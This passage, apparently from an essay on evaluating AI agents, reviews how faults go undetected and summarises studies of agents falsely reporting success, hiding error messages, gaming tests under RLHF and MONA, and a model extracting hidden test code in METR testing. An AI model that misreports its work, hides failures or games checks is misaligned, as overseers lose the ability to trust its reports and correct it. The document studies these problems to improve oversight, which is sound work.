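Suppose the evaluator plants 40 faults and the reviewers catch 8, or 20 percent. They also find 12 real faults. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there are about 12/0.20 = 60 real faults, of which they missed 48. The 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate is 9 to 36 percent, which gives a total of about 34 to 133 real faults. The uncertainty is greater than this range shows, because the number of real faults they caught also depends on chance.

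Unlike a random audit, this method doesn't require reviewers to find every fault, because the evaluator already knows where the planted ones are. But the planted faults have to be as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant faults they can easily imagine, such as a refund for the wrong amount, while real faults may involve a combination of steps that each look normal. If reviewers catch 20 percent of the planted faults but only 5 percent of the real ones, the 12 real faults they found imply a total of 240, four times the estimate of 60.

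Faults from past incidents are usually more realistic than invented ones, but they come from failures that somebody eventually noticed. A test that uses them may therefore still overestimate how many of the other failures reviewers would catch.

### Two independent reviewers

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a second catch is roughly the share of the population they caught the first time.

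For agents, two reviewers examine the same runs without seeing each other's findings. Suppose the first finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 20, or 30 percent. If the second reviewer also found 30 percent of all failures, there are 15/0.30 = 50. In general, if the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ failures and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

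N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The two reviewers found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, so about 21 of the estimated 50 remain unfound. Nobody has to plant faults or know the true number in advance. But with so few shared findings, the estimate is sensitive to chance. If the reviewers had shared 4 failures instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 75.

The formula assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other found it. If some failures are obvious and others subtle, both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones, so their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Two model judges built on the same language model may also miss the same failures, so their agreement can make the search look more complete than it is. If instead one reviewer looks mainly for payment mistakes and the other mainly for privacy violations, they will share few findings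 and the estimate will be too high.

### Harm that isn't in the transcript

Reviewers can find only the failures that are visible in the material they examine. Suppose an agent causes 100 failures, of which 50 are visible in the transcripts. If two reviewers independently find 30 of the visible failures each, they will have about 18 in common. Capture-recapture then gives an estimate of 30 × 30/18 = 50, which is correct for the visible failures but leaves out the other 50. Planting faults in transcripts has the same limitation, and so does a random audit in which the auditors read only transcripts.

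An auditor investigating the lost experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe might learn from the transcript only that the agent had cleared a large directory, and would have had to ask the owner what was in it. To check a migration, an auditor would have to compare the new database with the original, which the company may have deleted by then. The agent's closing message can't replace these checks, because agents sometimes misreport their work.

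To measure harm, an audit therefore has to go beyond the transcript of each sampled run, for instance by checking account records or calling the customer. This costs much more per run, so the samples are smaller and the confidence intervals wider. Some data can still be missing. If a company calls 400 customers whose tickets its agent closed, and 160 don't answer, it can't assume that they are like the other 240, because customers who gave up on the company may be the least likely to answer.

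Sometimes even the people who were harmed don't know it, so they can't tell the auditor. If an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer may never find out, and an auditor who only asks whether the customer was satisfied won't find out either.

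## When the agent influences what the evaluator sees

The agent's own messages and actions can affect whether anyone notices a failure, as customers' behavior did in the insurance and support examples. When a refund fails, a customer who is told "your refund has been processed" will probably wait for the money, while one who is told that the agent couldn't process it will ask someone else.

Suppose a company learns of every failure that its agents admit, but of only 20 percent of those they report as successes. Two agents each handle 10,000 conversations. The first fails in 500 and admits 400 of these failures, so the company knows of 400 + 0.2 × 100 = 420. The second fails in 1,000 and admits 100, so the company knows of 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 280. The second agent fails twice as often, but the company has a third fewer failures on record for it. (These figures are invented.)

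An agent can improve its record either by failing less or by making its failures harder to notice. A detection rate measured for one version of an agent may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the customers and the complaint form stay the same, so the company has to repeat its random audits for each version.

An agent can mislead an evaluator without intending to. For example, it may end every conversation with the same confident message, whether or not its last action worked.

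### Failures that agents report as successes

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often failed runs are false successes. The main data are 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program had already checked the final state of each run, and 1,730 had failed.

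Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. By this method, 616 of the failures (36 percent) were false successes and 753 (44 percent) were admitted failures. The other 361 messages matched both categories or neither.

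The agents falsely claimed success in 45 percent of their failed runs in the airline domain and 48 percent in the retail domain. They did so in about 600 of the 4,538 runs they completed across the two domains. Even if they claimed success in every completed run, about 12 percent of those claims were false.

In the telecom domain, agents admitted 79 percent of their failures, and only 3 percent of failures were false successes. The simulated user in this domain can also act on the system and check its state, so a user who sees that a phone still doesn't work may tell the agent before the conversation ends. But the 3 percent is only 15 runs from one domain, and troubleshooting a phone differs from changing a booking in other ways too. Advani therefore treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis.

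The rates also varied between models, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. In its false successes, the written reasoning tended to contain reasons why an action should have worked rather than a check of whether it had. This looks more like a mistake than a plan to deceive the customer, but the written reasoning isn't conclusive because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

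Labels based on wording can be wrong, so Advani also used AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Agents there end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a separate program checks what they did. Agents reported success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with such a report. The share was 88.2 percent on the easiest tasks and 70.1 percent on the hardest.

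The AppWorld runs used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure may not apply to current agents. Advani also left out runs that ended without a report, as well as two of the four agent designs, because those designs always reported success when they finished.

### Why model judges miss false successes

Advani also tested five model judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 of the customer-service runs, with five versions of the instructions.

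The measure was *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score for likely failure than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1.

The highest score from any judge was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read the transcript without the agent's last message. With that message included, it scored 0.58. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, so missing information can't fully explain the low scores.

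A second comparison suggests that the agents' claims of success misled the judges. Advani paired false successes with admitted failures. In 70 to 82 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the instructions, the judge rated the admitted failure as more likely to have failed. Both runs in each pair had failed, so a judge that checked the facts would have had little reason to score them differently. A company that ranked its agents with these judges would favor agents that don't admit their failures.

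Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani trained classifiers on counts of words and word pairs in runs whose true result was known. On tasks that weren't in the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. For AppWorld, the classifiers counted the agent's requests to the apps rather than counting words, and they reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. In AppWorld's false successes, the agent had often made many requests to read data and few to change it, whereas agents that admitted failure had often retried a change several times.

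All of the AppWorld runs behind these scores had failed, so the 0.95 measures how well the classifier distinguishes false successes from admitted failures, whereas a company needs to distinguish false successes from real ones. The 0.54 is weak evidence against the judges, because Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always no.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10 percent of the customer-service runs, the classifier caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge only 13 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The reported shares of correct flags imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge could have caught only a little over a fifth of the false successes in its test by flagging 10 percent of the runs.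 AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the scores of 0.64 and 0.83 are a fairer comparison.

The study is a single-author workshop paper. A manual check of 200 failures agreed with the text-based labels in 91.5 percent of cases. Because the labels came from the last message, a classifier could have scored well by learning the same phrases, but one trained without that message did almost as well. The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of each domain. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or vice versa, AUROC fell to about 0.7. A company would therefore need examples from its own domain whose true results it had already checked.

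Newer judges may do better than the ones in the study, which date from 2024 and 2025. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the transcript directly with the state of the system.

### Training on what the evaluator sees

Training an agent on such evaluations changes its behavior. If evaluators prefer runs that end with a confident message, training makes confident messages more common, including after failures.

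Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed this problem mathematically for RLHF. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the system, but the human evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log. The evaluator compares pairs of runs and tends to choose the one that seems better. Let G(s) be the true value of a run *s*, and O(s) what the evaluator sees of it. Several different runs can produce the same log, so the evaluator gives each possible run s′ a probability B(s′ | O(s)). The run's apparent value is the average over these possibilities:

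G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With enough comparisons, it learns the apparent values and trains the agent to maximize their average, J_obs, instead of the average true value, J.

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong, compared with some reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the agent's runs by more on average, and the policy has a higher average apparent value.
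- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the agent's runs by less on average, but the policy has a lower average true value.

An overjustifying agent gives the evaluator more accurate information but gives up too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition refers to what the agent wants or believes, so an agent can meet either one without intending to deceive.

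Their main theorem concerns two policies. One looks best to the evaluator but isn't actually best, and the other is best but doesn't look best. If the state fully determines what the evaluator sees, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the one that is best. The reason is short. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then

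J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

### An agent that can hide error messages

In one of their examples, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, software for running programs on the card. It has three policies:

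1. Stop after installing the drivers.
2. Try to install CUDA and log any errors.
3. Try to install CUDA with a command that discards error messages.

A successful installation is worth 11 in total, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, and a failure that appears in the log is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user dislikes not being told. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure.

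Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees such a log thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent hid a failure. The log then has an apparent value of 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, although its true value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. Logging errors has a true and apparent value of 3.5. RLHF trains the agent to hide errors because hiding them has the higher apparent value, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

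With these values, hiding errors looks better than logging them unless the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or 83 percent. But a more suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. If the installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time and the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90 percent, the best policy is now to stop after the drivers.

| Policy | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
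|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case, if the agent stops, the evaluator suspects it of hiding a failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the visible error shows that it hid nothing. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true reward by 3.5 compared with stopping. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this example, the level of suspicion at which the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them matched the theory's prediction.

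The evaluator is misled only because its assumed level of suspicion doesn't match what the agent does. If it knew that this agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, it would infer a failure from a log that mentions only the drivers, and it would value hiding errors at 3, the true value. More generally, Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true average values are equal if the evaluator knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly. They consider this unrealistic, especially as the policy changes during training. A company could get closer to it by auditing a random sample of runs from each version of the agent.

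### Modeling what the evaluator can see

Lang and colleagues instead propose including the evaluator's limited view in the training method. If developers know what the evaluator saw and how probable the evaluator considered each possible explanation, they can look for true values that would explain the evaluator's choices.

This doesn't always give a unique answer. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so only the average value of the two kinds of success can be inferred from the evaluator's choices. Training could wrongly assign a very high value to success with errors hidden and a low value to success with errors logged, and still fit those choices. An agent trained on these values would still hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. Formally, it is the set of all changes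 to the values of runs that could come from a reward for each state and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases in which standard RLHF had produced the wrong policy. It led to the best policy in three but failed in the first case in the table, where the agent still hid errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory allowed a wrong answer there too.

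The correction is therefore reliable only if there is no ambiguity. Without ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated values. But developers still have to know those beliefs fairly well, which is difficult because they differ from person to person. An evaluator of a complex system won't have probabilities for every possible state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modeling beliefs only about the features that matter, such as whether the software works. They also mention combining low-effort evaluations based on a partial view with some high-effort ones based on a full view, and letting evaluators question the agent about what happened.

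Their theory assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the system, so it doesn't cover an agent that reports its own results. This omission is important because false successes depend on such reports. Lang and colleagues mention this problem and give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and says they are growing when they are not.

### Experiments with human evaluators

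Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder for people to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program. They could consult the passage and run the programs on their own tests.

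For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, which predict human approval and provide the reward during training. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests of their own.

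| Task and reward | Change in approval of all outputs (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. An evaluator who relied on approval would have concluded that training had made the models better. The evaluators didn't try less hard when judging the trained models, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on each program.

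The question-answering results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't reward an answer for agreeing with it. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which wasn't enough to determine the answer for about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the agent knows more than the evaluator, but here neither the agent nor the reward model could usually tell which answer was right.

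Chandna and colleagues fixed both problems, switched to a newer model, prompted it to reason before answering, and repeated the training with general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, where guessing would give 50. When they put the two problems back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone may not explain the original result. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading answers, and say this has happened in products trained on users' ratings.

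*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They wrote that they had withheld the passage deliberately because people with little time can't check a long text either. However, the evaluators in their study did have the passage, though only for three minutes. The result is best read as showing what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, a more extreme condition than ordinary RLHF.

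The programming result is stronger evidence, although about 30 percent of the problem descriptions were also cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first one. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find.

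Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar probe almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had trained to write it. On the programs from the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore miss errors that became convincing only because training rewarded approval.

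## Judging how the agent worked

Medicine faces the same difficulty, because patients can recover despite poor care or die despite good care. In the 1960s, the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed assessing medical care by its structure (the conditions of the work, such as staff and equipment), its process (what doctors and nurses do for the patient) and its outcome (what happens to the patient's health). For an AI agent, the structure includes its model, tools and permissions, and the process is the series of steps in the transcript. At PocketOS, keeping the backups on the same volume as the live data was a fault in the structure, and deleting that volume without checking it was a fault in the process.

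A process review can check whether the agent took the required steps, whether each step was sound, and whether the agent's statements match what it saw and did. Suppose an agent handles refunds and must first confirm the customer's identity. If it confirms the identity but misreads the purchase date, it has followed the procedure and still made an unsound decision. If it refuses the refund but tells the customer that the money is coming, its statement doesn't match its action. Reviewers can look for all of these faults on the day of the run.

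### Why steps reveal differences sooner

Process review can also require far less data. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, imagined two hospitals that each treat 450 heart attack patients a year and differ only in the care they give. They estimated from clinical trials that four proven kinds of drug, including aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, could lower mortality from 30 percent to 14 percent if every suitable patient received them. Hospital A uses none of these drugs, and hospital B uses some. The table shows how long an evaluator would need to collect data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

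| Mortality at hospital B (30% at hospital A) | Comparing deaths | Comparing records of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |
| 25% | 3 years | About 3 weeks (27 patients per hospital) |
| 21% | 1 year | Less than 2 weeks (12 patients per hospital) |

A standard formula explains the gap. To distinguish two rates, p₁ and p₂, with this chance of success and at the usual 5 percent significance level, an evaluator needs about

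n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases from each hospital. For mortality rates of 30 and 29 percent, this gives about 32,600 patients, or 73 years of admissions. Full treatment lowers mortality by 16 points, so a difference of one point means that hospital B treats about 6 percent of its patients and hospital A treats none. For those two rates the formula gives about 120 patients, and a standard correction for small numbers raises this to about 150, or four months of admissions.

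The difference in treatment is about six times as large as the difference in mortality, and the formula squares the difference. Treatment rates are also less noisy. Many heart attack patients live or die whatever the hospital does, but a hospital that never gives a drug has a treatment rate of exactly zero.

By the same formula, the company would need about 21,000 migrations by each of the two migration agents to tell them apart by their losses, even if it noticed every loss immediately. If the careful agent always runs the restore test and the careless one never does, four transcripts from each are enough to show a statistically significant difference.

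This advantage exists only because earlier trials had shown that the drugs save lives. Mant and Hicks call process measures inappropriate where no evidence links a step to better outcomes, and unwieldy where a great many steps matter. Their comparison also leaves out factors such as the cardiac arrest team's skill, which death rates would reflect. *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001) likewise says that an advantage of outcome measures is that they can reflect all aspects of care, including technical skill that is otherwise hard to measure.

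The link between a restore test and lost records is fairly obvious, but many instructions to agents have no comparable evidence behind them. Evaluators can look for evidence in their own transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a behavior occurs in successful and failed runs, then calculating a risk ratio. If 6 percent of an agent's runs end in an error when it doesn't reread a record after changing it, and 2 percent when it does, the risk ratio is 3. But the agent may skip the check mainly on long tasks, which go wrong more often anyway, so Kirgis and colleagues warn against claiming a causal effect without an experiment. A company could run one by requiring the check in a random half of its runs.

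If the failure is very rare, such an experiment needs as many runs as an outcome review would, but the company has to do it only once. It can then use the result to judge later agents by their steps, just as different hospitals rely on the same drug trials.

### Checking the required steps

Gritta and colleagues wrote checklists of required steps for 20 research tasks. One task is to find how many points Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in the race after the one where Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. Its checklist has 12 questions, such as whether the agent looked up the 2012 race calendar and whether it used code to add up the points. A model judge reads the full transcript and answers yes or no to each question. The compliance score is the share of yes answers, with more weight on the steps that matter most.

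Three agents attempted this task. The one based on GPT-4.1 found the right answer but scored 84 out of 100, because it added up the points without running code. The one based on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but gave a wrong answer after making a mistake about the drivers. The one based on o3-mini scored 25. It also gave a wrong answer, but it had skipped the race calendar and pretended to run code. A grader that checked only the answer would have given the last two agents the same score.

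A checklist can also miss errors, as the score of 97 shows, because an agent may use the right tools in the right order and still misunderstand what they return. If the user needs only a correct total, the agent that scored 84 did better. The scores may be more useful for predicting how the agents would handle other tasks, but a study of 20 tasks is too small to show that.

### Rewarding each step

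Graders can also judge the content of each step. If a model is asked how many of 36 pencils are left after 4 break, it could misread 36 as 34, subtract 2 instead of 4, and still get the right answer, 32. Training on final answers would reward both mistakes. In *process supervision*, the model gets feedback on each step instead. According to *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), Uesato and colleagues proposed this approach in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023.

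Supporters of process supervision argue that for long tasks, such as planning research or setting policy, developers can't collect enough final results to train a model, but people can often judge the shorter steps that make up the work. They also argue that a model trained on results will eventually learn to manipulate the measurement if that is easier than doing the task. But training a whole system on its final result usually produces better scores for that result, so developers are under pressure to train this way. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained on final results have largely replaced those built from separate, understandable parts.

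Grading each step doesn't by itself prevent manipulation, because ordinary reinforcement learning also gives an early step credit for later rewards. At step *i*, it favors the action that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ)]

Here r is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, the sum covers all later steps *j*, and γ is a factor that can give distant rewards less weight. An early action can therefore earn credit by making a later grader easier to fool. Farquhar and colleagues remove the sum and train the model to maximize

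r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing the action's consequences. The method is called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

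In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Valid and correct tests earned a reward even if they covered very little of the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all had the same correct output. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model received the same feedback, but the program's reward no longer influenced which tests it learned to write. It earned less reward than with ordinary training but wrote better programs.

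Farquhar and colleagues repeated this ten times with each method. Gemini could already program well, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which made the setup artificial.

MONA's main drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies if the overseer doesn't recognize them as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later understood to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing it. The method also can't prevent tricks that need only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first. They see it as preparation for much more capable systems.

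A further experiment shows why the overseer must not use actual results. A model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When the overseer approved rewrites based on how well a fixed copy of the decision-making model decided from them, the model in training learned to signal nationality through tone. Farquhar and colleagues see this as a danger in hindsight feedback generally, including the simulated consequences that Liang and colleagues used to make shopping assistants more honest. Such feedback may improve single answers, but it can reward a model for an early step that sets up a later trick.

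### Successes that break the rules

Process review can reveal corrupt successes, which are runs where the agent broke the rules but the final state passes even an accurate check. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for them with Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a method that compares what the agent saw, said and did with each other and with the rules it received.

| Check | What the reviewer compares | Example of a violation |
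|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | What the agent saw and what it said | The agent says a flight leaves at 5 p.m. when the booking system shows 11 p.m. |
| Policy faithfulness | The rules and what the agent said about them | The agent promises 48 hours of free cancellation, which the policy doesn't offer |
| Policy compliance | The rules and what the agent did | The agent changes the destination of a booking, which the policy forbids |
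| Execution consistency | What the agent said and what it did | The agent agrees to transfer the customer to a person and never does |

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-5 was also the judge, and applied the four checks using the rules and the full transcript. It also checked whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it had answered their questions. A success counted as corrupt if it failed any of these six checks.

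| Agent and domain | Runs that reached the required state | Runs that also passed all six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

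On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own measure but lower when the checks were included. Including the checks reduced reliability even more sharply. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58 percent of the retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24 percent.

In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member. The database hadn't changed, so the benchmark recorded a success. A colleague who relied on the note might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to, and the loss would have appeared in the colleague's work rather than the agent's.

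Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks by hand and confirmed 124, which is good evidence that most of the reported violations were real. The review doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, and because the judge was built on GPT-5, it might have been more lenient with GPT-5's own runs. The checks also treat all violations alike, so a small misstatement about baggage disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does. This means the figures of 27 to 78 percent measure how often something was wrong, but not how much harm it would have caused.

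The severity of violations matters even more when interpreting the results of *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). The paper's tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and a model judge to check each transcript against them. AgentPex also predicts which tool calls the task should need. The researchers applied it to 424 runs from τ²-bench. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect benchmark score in 58 runs, and 48 of those contained at least one violation.

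Most of these runs shared one minor violation. The instructions told the agent not to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call, but Claude did so in 128 of its 140 runs, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have included this violation. It needn't affect the customer or the database. The agent based on o4-mini never broke this rule, but Sharma and colleagues found seven cases where it skipped a required identity check. A company would probably worry more about those seven cases than about hundreds of messages sent at the wrong time.

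AgentPex's scores are also only loosely related to results. Successful runs averaged 70.2 out of 100 on its measure of how well an agent followed the rules for its responses, while failed runs averaged 56.9. The measure distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5. Many of the rules may therefore have little effect on whether the agent completes its task. Some, such as identity checks, exist to prevent harm that the benchmark doesn't measure.

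### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

Sometimes an evaluator has to judge how an agent worked before calculating a meaningful score. METR (2026), an organization that tests the capabilities of AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, some of its submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

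| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is about 24 times as long as the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and few such tasks exist. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

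How to count attempts that cheated depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer who needs working software gets nothing from a program that exploits hidden tests, so for that customer cheating is a failure. But an attempt that cheated doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Any cheating that METR didn't detect still counts as a success, even in the estimate of 11.3 hours.

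Kirgis and colleagues argue that any credible evaluation of agents requires this kind of investigation, which they call log analysis and define as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. They consider the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that an agent that succeeds through a shortcut nobody foresaw has shown ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate how it works. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that finds the answer in a file the developers left behind may fail on the next project if there is no such file.

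Log analysis can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. When they excluded these tasks, the share of tasks that an agent could pass five times out of five, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Some of the same errors may affect the airline results of Cao and colleagues, depending on which version of the benchmark they used.

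In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar reliability scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline whose customers often argue with the agent would learn more from this difference than from the scores.

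Evaluators can also use transcripts to check that the test itself worked. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) illustrates this by checking logs from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, before drawing conclusions about the agents.

A practical objection is that transcripts are too long for people to read, so evaluators need model judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behavior in a transcript is much easier than completing a task that takes thousands of steps. That seems right for behaviors like deleting a database or calling a forbidden tool. It is less convincing for subtler failures, since the judges in Advani's study did only slightly better than chance at recognizing false successes. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a judge's labels with people's labels on transcripts not used to write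 the judge's instructions.

They also point out that the judge's purpose determines which of its mistakes matter. If a company is looking for rare disasters such as deleted databases, it can tolerate false alarms, because people can check the few runs that the judge flags, but it needs a judge that misses very few disasters. To estimate how often a common behavior occurs, or whether it causes failures, the company has to control both false alarms and misses.

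### Valid alternatives and trivial deviations

A process review can be too strict as well as too lenient. If reviewers compare a run with one approved series of steps, they may mark down an agent for finding a better route or for deviations that make no difference.

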